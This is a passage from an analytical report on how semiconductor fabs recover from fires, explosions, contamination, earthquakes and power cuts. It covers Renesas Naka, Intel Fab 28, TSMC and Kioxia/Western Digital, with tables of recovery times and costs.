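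### Why deliveries kept slipping

Renesas met its first target of restarting within a month. It then missed its target of 50 percent capacity by the end of April and reached full capacity 24 days after its end-of-May target. Shipments fell even further behind schedule.

| Date of forecast | When Renesas expected normal shipments | Days after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Late June | about 100 |
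| 19 April | Early July | 107 to 110 |
| 25 June | Third week of July | about 120 |
| 29 July | Mid-August | about 150 |

The first forecast depended on getting every necessary machine by the end of April. Renesas expected to begin shipping surviving wafers from the first floor about 60 days after the fire and those from the second floor about 90 days after. These shipments could begin well before any newly started wafer was finished, so they helped fill the gap in supply.

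On 29 July, more than a month after N3 had regained its full capacity, shipments were still only about 90 percent of their earlier level. Renesas gave several reasons. Some large parts installed after the fire needed unexpected adjustments. A major part also failed in a lithography machine, which stood idle until a replacement arrived. The company thought this failure was unrelated to the fire. Small faults like these happen all the time in a fab, but Renesas normally had enough stock and spare capacity to absorb them. Now it had neither, so a single fault could delay deliveries.

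Shibata said finished wafers were coming out of N3 that same week at about 30 percent above regular capacity. Later in the call, Renesas told an analyst that the rate was 70 percent above the level before the fire. Both numbers could be correct if N3 had been running at about three quarters of its capacity before the fire. Utilization across Renesas' fabs was in the mid-70s percent range that quarter, although the fire and a February earthquake had lowered the average. If N3 did have that much spare capacity, it could make up lost production in a way that a full fab could not.

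Wafers had piled up during the partial restart, and the rate may have exceeded 100 percent because a large group of them reached the final steps together. Faster replacement machines would also have helped. Renesas still expected N3's total output for July to September to fall short of its old capacity by about 0.2 months' worth, or roughly six days of production.

By October, Renesas was reporting that the gross margin of its automotive business had risen by 5.4 percentage points in a quarter. It attributed about two of those points to better production at Naka as the plant recovered (*Third Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call*, 2021).

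### What the fire cost

Two days after the fire, Renesas estimated that the stoppage would cost ¥17 billion a month. It later lowered the estimate to ¥13 billion because the first had included other production lines. Data Center Dynamics still reported the ¥17 billion figure when N3 was at 88 percent of capacity.

In April, Renesas expected the fire to reduce its revenue for the quarter by ¥17 billion, but the actual reduction was ¥12.6 billion. Although the company had lost the use of a major fab for a month, its total revenue rose 7 percent from the previous quarter, to ¥217.9 billion, because demand was strong and N3 had accounted for only about a fifth of sales.

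Profit fell by almost as much as revenue. Renesas recovered sales by paying other manufacturers to make the chips, but this did little to cover N3's fixed costs, which continued while the building stood idle. Renesas also had to pay for repairs and write off ruined wafers. In May, Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021) forecast that the fire would reduce first-half operating profit by ¥23.9 billion. The actual reduction was ¥21.7 billion, or about $200 million, and another ¥3 billion of expenses followed in the third quarter.

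The half-year cost equals about nine days of the whole company's revenue, slightly more than the eight days Western Digital lost at Yokkaichi and far more than TSMC lost in any of its outages described above. Renesas's April forecast did not include any insurance payments, so the final cost may have been lower.

In July, Renesas also expected to spend about ¥28 billion in total to replace the burned machines and make production more stable. This was more than the profit it lost to the fire over the half-year. The company used part of the repair work to raise N3's capacity by ordering larger components, some of which would take until the following year to install.

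### The effect on carmakers

When the fire broke out, carmakers already expected to build 1.5 million fewer vehicles because of the wider chip shortage, according to Data Center Dynamics. Renesas had about ¥2 billion of finished products from N3 in stock, less than five days of the building's output. In April, Shibata said that stocks at the company and its distributors had hit bottom and that customers were using chips as soon as Renesas made them.

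In June, the Daiwa Institute of Research (2021) forecast that Japanese car production would recover only moderately until around July because of the damage at Naka. The forecast doesn't include the number of cars the fire prevented carmakers from building.

That number would be hard to work out even with good data. A car needs chips from many suppliers, and one missing part can stop an assembly line. Renesas' automotive sales rose by 2.8 percent in the quarter after the fire, compared with 10.6 percent for its industrial and consumer business. By the autumn, stocks of its automotive chips were growing because carmakers had cut production. Renesas explained that customers often lacked other parts and could not finish their products. More chips from Naka would not necessarily have meant more cars then.

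Renesas was still short of stocks after the outage ended. It wanted to build a die bank, a reserve of unpackaged chips, but Shibata expected this to start filling only around the second quarter of 2022, a year after the restart, because demand would absorb nearly everything the company made before then. In the meantime, Renesas would have been about as badly prepared for a second fire as it was for the first.

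### The explosion at Intel's Fab 28

Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, stopped for a shorter time. On 14 October 2026, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading the cylinder from a truck, killing two people and injuring a third. The fab makes laptop and server processors on Intel's 10-nanometer-class technology, which is a few generations old. Two days later, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* that Intel already had too little capacity for this technology.

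Intel said little about production until its earnings call at the end of the month, when its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, revealed that the fab had been shut for about two weeks. He expected production to restart by the end of that week but did not guarantee it, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). A restart by 1 November would have come 18 days after the explosion, compared with 29 at Naka. The restart was still only expected when Globes published its article that day, and it remains unconfirmed. Even a restart by then would give little indication of when the fab would reach full capacity, since Naka restarted at less than a tenth of its capacity.

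Intel expected to lose about $600 million in revenue across the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. Zinsner put the loss for the 2026 quarter at about $300 million and called the assessment preliminary because Intel was still checking which wafers in the line it could use.

The split between the quarters suggests that Intel expected more than a two-week stop. A two-week stop alone would have reduced deliveries for only about two weeks, probably before the end of the year. A similar loss in the next quarter makes more sense if Intel expected to scrap wafers that were early in the process, or to restart the fab slowly. Packaging and testing could also have pushed some of the gap into January.

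Globes called the damage the worst documented at any Intel factory. But the explosion happened during unloading, so the production machines may have been damaged much less than those at Naka. If so, recovery could be more like that after a power cut, depending mostly on the condition of the wafers and how long requalification takes.

The financial news that week made the explosion look more costly than it was. Intel's shares fell by nearly 30 percent over two days, and the company cut its revenue forecast for the quarter from $17 billion to between $15 billion and $16 billion. The explosion accounted for only about a fifth of that cut, measured to the midpoint of the new range. A shortage of memory chips and weaker sales of personal computers also contributed.

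### Other fires

The fire at SK Hynix's memory-chip plant in Wuxi, China, on 4 September 2013 is perhaps the closest parallel to Naka. SK Hynix restarted part of the plant within days, so it could make some chips during repairs, but it did not expect to restore full production until November. At Naka, by contrast, production on even the undamaged floor had to wait for the damaged one.

Fires hit three more sites in 2026. Two broke out in less than two weeks at SK Hynix's campus in Cheongju, South Korea. *Second fire in less than two weeks disrupts SK Hynix's Cheongju* (Tsai, 2026) reported on 12 June that the second fire disrupted operations and led to the evacuation of thousands of workers. An evacuation can stop work across a large site even when a fire damages only a small part of it, so the number of people evacuated doesn't indicate how much output was lost. The report gives no restart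 date.

GlobalWafers produces the blank wafers that fabs make into chips. On 20 July 2026, a fire hit a production line for 8-inch wafers at its plant in Novara, Italy. The company announced a partial restart on 14 September, 56 days later, and said the recovery was slightly ahead of schedule (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). The restart took almost twice as long as Naka's, although making wafers takes far fewer steps than making chips. The number of steps matters less before a restart than afterward, because the first weeks are spent cleaning, making repairs and obtaining equipment.

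The work that resumed at Novara was epitaxy, in which a machine grows a thin layer of very pure crystal on a wafer's surface. Episil-Precision, a Taiwanese company that specializes in the same process, had a fire at one of its five sites on 28 October 2026. The site accounted for less than 10 percent of the company's output, and the company expected to restart its lines there within two weeks, according to *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* (Huang, 2026). Even a much longer stop would have left the company with at least 90 percent of its capacity.

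Most of these dates are for a restart, and several are forecasts. Renesas predicted its restart accurately but was too optimistic about when it would return to full capacity and normal shipments, which suggests that restart forecasts are more reliable than forecasts of full recovery. An owner can plan the cleaning of a room fairly well, but it's harder to predict when the last supplier will deliver or how many faults will appear once a complicated production line is running again.

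Asahi Kasei Microdevices had a much worse fire, which broke out on 20 October 2020 at its fab in Nobeoka, in southern Japan, and burned for more than three days. The company did not reopen the fab, so there is no date on which its capacity recovered. Other manufacturers made the company's chips instead, and customers could eventually buy replacements, some of them redesigned. An average recovery time based only on fabs that reopened would leave out this case and make fires look less damaging than they are.

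## Why can one bad batch of material cost more than a shutdown?

Fab staff notice a fire or a power cut at once and can start limiting the damage the same day. But a bad batch of a chemical may not stop any machines, so the fab keeps running and ruining wafers until someone notices. TSMC lost more to one bad batch of photoresist than to the computer virus that had stopped its machines five months earlier. In 2022, two makers of flash memory lost output equal to about a twelfth of the industry's quarterly total because of a contaminated material.

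### The cost of finding out late

Fabs inspect wafers at many points, but some defects don't show until the chips go through electrical tests. The first sign is then a low yield, meaning that fewer of the chips on a wafer work than usual. By that time, the fab may have been using the same material on other wafers for weeks. A simple formula gives the number at risk:

wafers exposed = affected starts per day × days undetected

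Affected starts are the new wafers each day that will receive the bad material. Suppose the fab in the earlier example, which starts about 3,300 wafers a day, has 1,000 affected starts a day because of a bad batch used at one step. If an inspection reveals the defect after two days, the fab has used the batch on 2,000 wafers, less than a day's output. If the defect shows up only in the final test 45 days later, the fab has used it on 45,000 wafers, or 13.5 days of output. Stopping the entire fab for two days without damaging any wafers would lose only 6,700 wafers of output.

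Discovering bad material late also wastes more machine time than a power cut does. A power cut hits many wafers when they are only partway through production, but a wafer that fails its final test has already been through every machine, and its replacement has to go through them all too.

The formula is only a rough guide. Some exposed wafers may still produce good chips, and the exposure ends when the batch runs out. But a material that the fab uses for several layers reaches more wafers each day than the formula gives, because wafers at different stages receive it at the same time.

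### TSMC's bad photoresist

On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered a problem at Fab 14B, which made 12- and 16-nanometer chips. A supplier's batch of photoresist contained an abnormally treated component, which created a foreign polymer in the resist. TSMC found the effect only "when the wafers deviated from normal yield" (TSMC, 2019), and then stopped using the batch.

The problem looked minor at first. Ten days later, bit-tech (2019) reported TSMC's statement that its financial forecast had not changed. Shilov (2019) reported in *TSMC Chip Yields Hit By Bad Chemical Batch* that TSMC hoped to ship the affected wafers by the end of March, with some delayed until the second quarter.

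On 15 February, after assessing all the affected wafers, TSMC decided to scrap more than it had first estimated. It expected the incident to reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. It also expected to recover about $230 million of this within the quarter, partly by moving up production planned for the second quarter and partly because demand had risen. TSMC lowered its revenue forecast for the quarter from $7.3–7.4 billion to $7.0–7.1 billion (*Guidance*, 2019).

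The decision to scrap more wafers came too late for TSMC to replace them within the quarter. Williams quotes a *Semiconductor Engineering* estimate that a wafer of roughly this generation takes about 60 days to make. A replacement started on 19 January could have been ready by 20 March, but one started on 15 February would not have been ready until mid-April.

TSMC expected to make up the scrapped wafers in the second quarter, adding about $550 million to that quarter's revenue. In April, its chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said most of them would be made up in that quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019). Demand was weak, and TSMC's revenue had fallen 24.5 percent from the previous quarter, so the company probably had spare machine time to make up the loss. Replacing a similar loss on its 3-nanometer lines, which have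 been nearly full since late 2025, would take much longer.

The incident cost TSMC much less than $550 million, because most of that sum was delayed sales. TSMC provisionally estimated the loss at NT$6.1 billion in its 2018 accounts but eventually booked NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million. Compensation from the supplier, which TSMC had said it would seek, may explain some of the reduction. TSMC also expected to regain about four fifths of the lost first-quarter earnings per share in the second quarter.

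| | Virus, August 2018 | Photoresist, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Stopped for up to three days | No stoppage reported |
| Expected cut in the quarter's revenue, before offsets | about $170 million (2%) | about $550 million (7.5%) |
| Recovery of the sales | About 75% within eight weeks | Most expected in the next quarter |
| Booked loss | NT$2.6 billion | NT$3.4 billion |

The bad photoresist delayed more than three times as much revenue as the virus. After the virus, TSMC could finish most of the wafers that had been waiting in the fab, but the bad photoresist forced it to start again with blank ones.

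TSMC hasn't confirmed how many wafers it scrapped. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* (Shilov, 2019) cites media reports of between 10,000 and 30,000, but these counts are probably too low. Even with 30,000 wafers, revenue of $550 million would mean more than $18,000 a wafer, which is far too much for a technology two generations behind TSMC's newest at the time. An early TechPowerUp report gave the same range but described the wafers as affected, not scrapped. If the later reports repeated that range, they missed TSMC's decision to scrap more.

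### Contaminated flash memory

Kioxia and Western Digital share flash memory fabs at Yokkaichi, where the 2019 power cut happened, and at Kitakami, hundreds of kilometers to the northeast. In late January 2022, a contaminated material disrupted production at both sites. The contamination affected only 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in layers, and Kioxia expected no effect on shipments of its older 2D flash, according to Kioxia's *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022).

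Two distant fabs are unlikely to lose power or catch fire in the same week, but they can easily use the same chemical. In Space Daily's *Contamination disrupts flash chip output at two Japan plants*, industry analyst Jim Handy told AFP that trouble at both sites implied a supplier had shipped bad chemicals. He warned that other flash makers probably bought from the same supplier. The companies' announcements didn't name the material or the supplier. If rivals received the same material, it did little visible harm, since two of the largest, Micron and SK Hynix, shipped more flash that spring.

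Western Digital (2022) announced on 9 February that it would lose at least 6.5 exabytes of flash. Both fabs were operating normally by late February, about a month after the contamination began, but had yet to return to full output. In March, Western Digital raised its estimate of the loss to about 7 exabytes, mainly over the first two quarters of the year.

Kioxia published no figure for its own loss. Stice (2022), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, assumed that Kioxia had lost at least as much as Western Digital because Kioxia received the larger share of the fabs' output. He estimated the combined loss at 13.5 to 14 exabytes, or about three weeks of the two companies' output. That was 23 to 24 percent of what they would have produced in the quarter and 8 to 9 percent of the industry's quarterly production. Western Digital later raised its own figure. Doubling the new figure gives 14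 exabytes, so Stice's range still looks reasonable, though it may be slightly low if Kioxia lost more than Western Digital.

The contamination cost Western Digital $203 million in charges that quarter, according to its *WDC Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). That was about four days of revenue, half as many days as the power cut cost. The power cut destroyed slightly less flash, but the loss was a much larger share of the company's output in 2019.

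Deliveries took longer to recover than the fabs did. Western Digital's flash shipments, measured by storage capacity, fell 14 percent in the first quarter. Its chief executive, David Goeckeler, said in April that they would not be "all the way back" in the second quarter, when they rose 6 percent. Kioxia's shipments fell by more than 20 percent that quarter, according to TrendForce's *Rising Contract Pricing Offsets Falling Demand* (2022). The contamination was only part of the cause, because the pandemic had also closed some packaging and testing plants.

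Kioxia's shipments then rose 23.5 percent in the third quarter, according to *Q3 NAND market down 18% QoQ and falling* (2022). They were still slightly below their first-quarter level, about seven months after the fabs had returned to normal operations.

### A price rise that lasted one quarter

Before the contamination, the market research firm TrendForce expected a slight oversupply of flash throughout 2022. It had forecast that prices would fall 5 to 10 percent in the second quarter, but after the news it predicted a rise of 5 to 10 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Issues at WD and Kioxia NAND Factories*. Wu, Yeh and Ao (2022) reported in *NAND Flash Pricing Set to Spike 5-10% in Q2* that some sellers stopped quoting prices while they tried to work out how much flash was missing.

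Contract prices rose by about 3 to 8 percent in the second quarter. If the original forecast was right, prices were roughly 8 to 18 percentage points higher than they would have been without the contamination. The average price of all flash sold rose by only 2.3 percent.

Rivals filled part of the gap. Data center drive buyers turned to Samsung and to Solidigm, which belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, according to Ao (2022), in *NAND Flash Pricing to Gain 5~10% in 2Q22*. Micron's flash shipments grew by 17 to 19 percent in the second quarter, and its flash revenue reached a record $2.29 billion. TrendForce attributed this partly to computer makers buying more because of the contamination. Samsung's shipments fell by nearly 10 percent, which TrendForce blamed on weak consumer demand.

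The same weak demand soon outweighed the missing supply. Inflation and the war in Ukraine were discouraging people from buying phones and laptops, and flash makers cut prices to clear their stocks. The average price fell 18.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global 3D NAND Market Shrinks by 24 Percent in Q3 2022*, and another 22.8 percent in the fourth, according to a TrendForce report on TechPowerUp. By the end of the year, flash cost about 35 percent less than in the first quarter. The contamination had interrupted the fall in prices for about three months. It would probably have raised prices more, and for longer, if demand had been strong and rivals had also been short of flash.

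### Catching bad material sooner

A fab can limit these losses by using a bad batch on fewer wafers each day or discovering it sooner. After the photoresist incident, TSMC said it had improved its own tests of incoming materials, tightened how suppliers certify their quality and strengthened its monitoring of production.

Testing a material on arrival offers the best protection, because a batch that fails never reaches a production wafer. The fab can check a sample against its specifications and process a few test wafers with the new batch before using it for customers' chips. But it can't test every delivery for every possible impurity, so it also depends on suppliers to keep their processes stable and to tell it when something changes.

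Monitoring during production can catch problems that the first tests miss. Engineers measure the films and patterns on wafers as they move through the fab. They can also test small circuits in the gaps between the chips long before the wafer is finished. In the example above, the bad material would reach 5,000 wafers if engineers found the defect after five days, compared with 45,000 if they found it after 45 days. But each measurement takes time and adds to the queues, so a fab normally checks only some of its wafers at selected steps.

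Batch tracing helps engineers find the cause when yield starts to fall. The fab's software records which batch of each material went onto which wafers, and at which machine. If the bad wafers all received resist from the same delivery, engineers can stop using it and set aside every other wafer it touched. Without such records, they would need longer to find the cause and might have to scrap many good wafers as a precaution.

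A fab can also introduce each new batch gradually. If the fab in the example used the new resist on only 100 wafers a day for the first two weeks, a defect that showed up in that time would affect at most 1,400 wafers. The trial would protect much less against a defect that took 45 days to appear. A longer trial isn't always practical, because many chemicals have a limited shelf life and the fab has to store enough of the old batch to keep running.

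Buying from two suppliers has a similar effect. If each provides half of a material, a bad batch from one reaches half as many wafers, and the fab has an alternative when it discovers the problem. The fab has to qualify the second supplier's product in advance, though, because even small differences between two resists can change the pattern they leave on a wafer. Qualifying a product after an incident could take months. A second supplier is less useful if both suppliers buy the same ingredient from the same producer.

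Newer fabs generally collect more data from their machines and wafers, and their software can flag small changes before yield falls. But finding a defect late also does more damage in these fabs, because their chips take longer to make. Williams quotes *Semiconductor Engineering* estimates that cycle time is about 40 days for 28-nanometer chips and 80 to 85 days for 7-nanometer chips. If a defect early in the process showed up only in the final test, a 7-nanometer fab would expose about twice as many wafers as a 28-nanometer fab of the same size. Better monitoring would have to halve the detection time to offset that difference.

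## What makes recovery take days in one case and months in another?

In the main outages on record, fabs took from three days to several months to regain full capacity, and one fab never reopened. Entries marked "expected" are the owners' forecasts.

| Outage | Restart | Full capacity | Output lost | Made up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, virus, 2018 | Within 2 days | 3 days | 2% of a quarter's revenue, delayed | 75% within eight weeks |
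| TSMC, earthquake, 2024 | Hours | 3 days | NT$3.0 billion | Most within the quarter (expected) |
| X-FAB, ransomware, 2020 | 8 days (one site) | 2 weeks (expected) | Almost none | Yes |
| Yokkaichi, power cut, 2019 | Gradual | 4 to 6 weeks or more | About 45 days | Stocks covered much of it |
| Samsung Austin, storm, 2021 | Not published | Over a month | 71,000 wafers affected | Not published |
| Yokkaichi and Kitakami, contamination, 2022 | Gradual | Over a month | About 3 weeks | Partly, by rivals |
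| TSMC, bad photoresist, 2019 | No stop reported | No stop reported | $550 million of revenue, delayed | Most in the next quarter (expected) |
| SK Hynix Wuxi, fire, 2013 | Days (part of the plant) | 2 to 3 months (expected) | Not published | Not published |
| Renesas Naka, fire, 2021 | 29 days | 97 days | About 51 days, plus scrap | About 90% within the year (expected) |
| Renesas Naka, earthquake, 2011 | 82 days | About 200 days, counting other fabs' output (expected) | More than 80 days | Partly, by other fabs |
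| Intel Fab 28, explosion, 2026 | 18 days (expected) | Unknown | $600 million of revenue (expected) | Unknown |
| Asahi Kasei, fire, 2020 | Never | Never | All | Other manufacturers took over |

Earthquakes caused some of the shortest outages and some of the longest, so the type of accident is a poor guide to recovery time. The amount of damage is a better guide. Much of the repair work happens at the same time, with one crew cleaning a room while the owner orders machines and engineers sort wafers. The slowest job therefore determines when the fab recovers, and which job is slowest differs from case to case.

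### Damage and ruined wafers

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged five of Renesas' ten wafer plants in Japan. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) reports that four of them resumed production within about a month. (Matsuo advised Renesas' predecessor companies until 2010.) The fifth, Naka, took almost three months. Its walls and ceilings had collapsed, people could walk into the cleanrooms in street shoes, and hundreds of machines were damaged. The Detroit Bureau reported that some of the largest had come loose from the floor and flipped over. Naka also had very little electricity at first because a nearby substation was damaged, but the damage to the plant itself probably explains most of the difference.

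The burned area can be a misleading measure of a fire's damage. Munich Re's *Catastrophic error* describes a 2013 fire at an Asian memory-chip plant, identifiable from the date as SK Hynix's in Wuxi. The flames reached only small parts of two cleanrooms, but smoke and soot spread much further. The rooms held more than 1,400 machines, and even those that looked undamaged needed checking. Property damage and lost business came to $860 million. Min (2016), in *Business Interruption*, attributes more than $600 million to physical damage and more than $200 million to lost business. After the power cut at Yokkaichi, by contrast, nearly all the machines survived and most of the loss was in flash memory.

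Losing power can also slow recovery. *Taiwan 403 Earthquake* (Lee, 2024), a review by the insurance broker Lockton, says chipmakers lost more from power cuts than from broken machines in past earthquakes. After Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, TSMC got full power back only on the fifth day. Its wafer production was 20 percent of normal that day and 90 percent on the eighth, Semiconductor Digest reported. After the 2024 earthquake, when the power stayed on, TSMC had every machine running within three days. But a fab doesn't always need a month to recover from a power cut. TSMC recovered much faster in 1999 than Yokkaichi did, even though TSMC's power cut was far longer. Chips had fewer layers in 1999, which may have helped.

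Outages of the same kind can also differ greatly in cost, depending on how many wafers are scrapped. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) lists a loss of $28 million to $35 million for a 2021 power cut at a TSMC fab for older chips, which involved 30,000 to 40,000 wafers. That is about $900 a wafer, compared with $3,800 to $5,100 at Samsung's Austin fab. TSMC probably saved most of its wafers, though they may also have been cheaper.

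### Replacement machines and requalification

Losing one machine can stop a whole fab if no other machine there does the same step. At Naka in 2021, most of the output had returned before the last replacement machine was running, because only a small part of production depended on it. The most advanced machines can take much longer to replace than those at Naka.

Repair can be faster than replacement. In 2011, Renesas's Naka plant was processing test wafers on both production lines within 45 days of the earthquake. Renesas could hardly have replaced hundreds of machines by then, so it must have repaired many of them or managed without them at first.

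Losing electricity, gas or water for even a fraction of a second pauses a fab's systems and requires a full recheck of equipment and product, according to NXP. These checks can go quickly when the machines are sound, as in TSMC's three-day recoveries, but take much longer after heavy damage. In 2011, Naka's two lines took 39 and 42 days to go from test production to mass production, about half of the whole stoppage, although repairs continued during that time. Munich Re adds that a restarted fab can need up to two months before enough of its chips work.

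Carmakers' suppliers also have to certify the production lines that make their microcontrollers, the small processors that control brakes, airbags and engines. After that, Renesas can't easily change a machine or a process setting. Matsuo cites a suggestion that this rule prolonged the 2011 recovery. It would also make a replacement machine less useful if it were a different model.

### The same plant in 2011 and 2021

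The 2021 fire at Naka struck one of the two buildings that the earthquake had damaged ten years earlier, so the two recoveries can be compared more directly than most.

| | Earthquake, 2011 | Fire, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines damaged | Hundreds, in two buildings | 23, in one building |
| Outside helpers per day, at peak | More than 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Early forecast of the restart | About 6 months | Within a month |
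| Mass production restarted in the N3 building | 87 days | 29 days |
| From first restart to first shipments | About 2 months | About 1 month (expected) |

The earthquake damaged at least ten times as many machines as the fire, but N3 took only three times as long to restart. With enough people, a company can repair many machines at once. The wait for shipments was probably shorter in 2021 because three quarters of the unfinished wafers survived the fire. In 2011, Renesas seems to have relied mostly on new wafers, which took about two months to make.

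Renesas' customers had good reason to help it recover in 2011. Toyota was dealing with 659 cases of suppliers in serious trouble, and Renesas was the most serious, according to The Truth About Cars' *An Unsung Hero Recalls How A Worldwide Crisis Was Averted* (2013). WardsAuto's *Day the World Stopped for Japanese Auto Industry* describes how carmakers and electronics companies sent engineers who worked around the clock with Renesas' staff for nearly a month. It was hard to get equipment to the plant because trains were down and gasoline was unavailable, a Renesas executive said in Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011).

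The forecasts improved as the help arrived. On 21 March, Renesas expected to restart mass production at the beginning of September. A week later it was aiming for July, and in April it moved the date for one of the two lines to 15 June, according to Renesas (2011). That line restarted on 1 June and the other on 6 June. The helpers may not have saved the full three months, because Renesas made its first forecast only ten days after the earthquake, when it knew little about the damage, and may have been too cautious.

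By June, Renesas (2011) expected supply to return to its earlier level at the end of September, a month sooner than planned. The forecast included chips from its other factories and outside foundries, so it doesn't show when Naka itself regained full capacity.

Afterward, Renesas aimed to restart within a month if another equally strong earthquake struck. It planned to strengthen its buildings and equipment, arrange second production sites and urge customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips. It also needed to trim its catalog of about 100,000 products because qualifying a second site for each would have cost too much.

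Later earthquakes caused much shorter stoppages. Renesas restored Naka's full capacity three days after an earthquake on 22 November 2016. It did so again on 1 January 2017, four days after announcing another stoppage. After another earthquake in March 2022, it expected to need about a week, according to Evertiq's *Renesas looks to return to normal following earthquake*. None of these earthquakes was nearly as strong as the one in 2011, so the one-month goal remains untested.

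The plans for stocks and second sites were less visibly successful. When N3 burned in 2021, a third of its products still had no alternative source, and the chip shortage had used up customers' stocks. A stronger building still protects against earthquakes after years without one, but stocks and second sites cost money every year, and a boom in demand can use up both the stocks and the spare capacity.

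### Other suppliers and spare capacity

Having several suppliers doesn't help a buyer if they all depend on the same fab. Toyota and Honda each bought electronic systems from several suppliers, but Matsuo found that those suppliers all got the same microcontrollers from Naka. The suppliers couldn't simply switch to another chip, because they had written software for that model and a substitute might respond at a slightly different speed. In June 2011, other factories were supplying 10 percent of Naka's earlier capacity, and Renesas expected this to reach 50 percent by October.

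Memory chips are more standardized, so buyers can switch suppliers more easily, but after a large outage they all try to switch at once. Munich Re describes a company that was about to launch a game console when the 2013 fire cut off its supply of memory chips. The company bought replacements at much higher prices and spent tens of millions of dollars on air freight. Its total loss was almost $500 million, more than half of what the fire cost the chipmaker.

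How quickly a fab can make up lost output depends on how busy it was before the outage. If it was using a share *u* of its capacity, it has 1 − *u* to spare, and so:

days to catch up = days of output lost × u ÷ (1 − u)

A fab that has lost 10 days of output needs 10 days to catch up if it was running at half capacity, 40 days at 80 percent and 190 days at 95 percent. Queues would make the real times longer.

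Spare capacity helps explain why the April 2024 earthquake did little lasting harm. Taiwan's fabs for older chips were running at 50 to 80 percent of capacity on average, and they quickly recovered their losses, according to TrendForce's analysis in Evertiq. Even UMC, a foundry where the earthquake displaced machines and broke quartz tubes, expected repairs to take no more than a week, TrendForce reported.

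Insurers have learned to be skeptical of plans to catch up on lost production. Min warns that a company's "make-up capability" is sometimes given too much weight, because many fabs are already running at full capacity and most recovery plans have never been tested in a real disaster.

### Outages that go unreported

Large companies have to explain large losses to investors, but they may tell nobody when a fab stops for an afternoon. The published cases therefore make the typical outage look longer than it is. At Naka, for example, three of the five stoppages described here lasted about a week or less, while the two famous ones lasted months. The famous cases alone would suggest that the plant takes more than three months to recover, but the median across all five is about a week.

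Several minor incidents in 2026 also caused only brief or limited disruption. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto in southern Japan on 28 July, electronics plants there stopped mostly for inspections, according to Yu's *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages* (2026). TSMC's fab in the area was back to normal within a week, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). A month later, a fire on the roof of a Vanguard fab in Taiwan had no major effect on production, according to Chen's *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production* (2026). Such events are unlikely to appear in lists of major losses. Only one of the eight earthquakes listed in Munich Re's *Earthquakes*, at Pohang in South Korea in 2017, had a minor effect on the chip industry.

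But this bias matters less for estimating how long a fab needs to recover from severe damage, because severe cases are the most likely to become public. Owners may also say little while the outcome is uncertain, as Intel did after the explosion at Fab 28. According to *Fire at Episil threatens tight epitaxial wafer supply* (Huang, 2026), the extent of the damage and the repair time were still unclear the day after the Episil fire in October 2026. First reports can therefore be too gloomy or too hopeful.

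Few studies compare many fabs. Insurers have good models of property damage but much weaker ones of the business lost afterward. *Improving Catastrophe Modeling for Business Interruption Insurance Needs* (Rose and Huyck, 2012) calls the formulas that convert damage into lost business crude, and notes that companies' own decisions during recovery complicate the estimates. Only about a dozen outages are well documented, too few to show how many days each cause adds. The worst-hit fabs also tended to get the most help, so the effects of damage and help are especially hard to separate.

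### Customers who wait

A company can recover its lost revenue while some of its customers still wait. If a chip ships in June instead of March, the year's sales look the same, but the buyer has gone without it for three months. Higher prices can also keep revenue up when fewer products ship. Min notes that Western Digital's gross margin increased after a 2011 flood in Thailand disrupted its hard disk production.

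How soon a buyer recovers also depends on whom the supplier chooses to serve first. After the 2013 fire, one buyer with a long-term contract was still receiving no chips the following January, although the fab was running again. Munich Re speculates that the chipmaker preferred to sell to others at the higher market price.

Some customers recover before the fab does. Toyota's production in Japan was down 54 percent from a year earlier in May 2011 but only 16 percent in June, before Naka had shipped anything from its restarted lines. Toyota must have found enough chips in stocks or from other sources. A customer's delay can therefore be shorter than the fab's recovery date suggests, as well as longer.

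### If the disruption is deliberate

Nearly all the outages in the record were accidents or natural disasters. The exceptions were ransomware attacks on X-FAB and the equipment supplier MKS by attackers who wanted money. Such attackers usually have little reason to keep a factory closed once the victim has paid or refused. A government trying to delay a rival would have a reason to prevent recovery, and none of these cases shows how well a fab could recover from that kind of attack.

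Accidents also tend to leave most potential helpers unharmed. Even in 2011, when the disaster hit a large region, most of Toyota's assembly plants in Japan were outside the damaged area, and companies could send thousands of people to Naka. In a war, engineers might be unable to travel, foreign suppliers unable to export machines, and other chipmakers might need the same help. Naka's recovery would probably have taken much longer under those conditions.

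Repeated disruptions could also do more harm than the same number of isolated accidents. A fab that has just recovered has few spare parts and little stock, so even a minor machine failure can delay deliveries, as one did at Renesas after the 2021 fire. A milder case occurred at Naka in November 2016, when a second earthquake struck two days after the first, while staff were still restarting machines. They finished the next day, but neither earthquake had done serious damage.

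A government might spend far more on recovery than a company would. The Naka fire cost Renesas about ¥25 billion in lost profit, and the company planned to spend another ¥28 billion on machines and improvements. The total is less than $500 million, under 1 percent of what TSMC planned to invest in 2026. A government that considered chips vital to its security could easily pay several times as much to put more crews on repairs, get priority from equipment suppliers or move machines from less important factories. It could also give an AI project first claim on the remaining chips, so the project might recover long before the fab did.

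Money would help most before the restart, when a fab is waiting for repairs and deliveries. At Naka in 2021, more than half of the lost output came from that period. Money would help less afterward, because new wafers still have to go through every step.

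## How hard would lost capacity for advanced AI chips be to replace?

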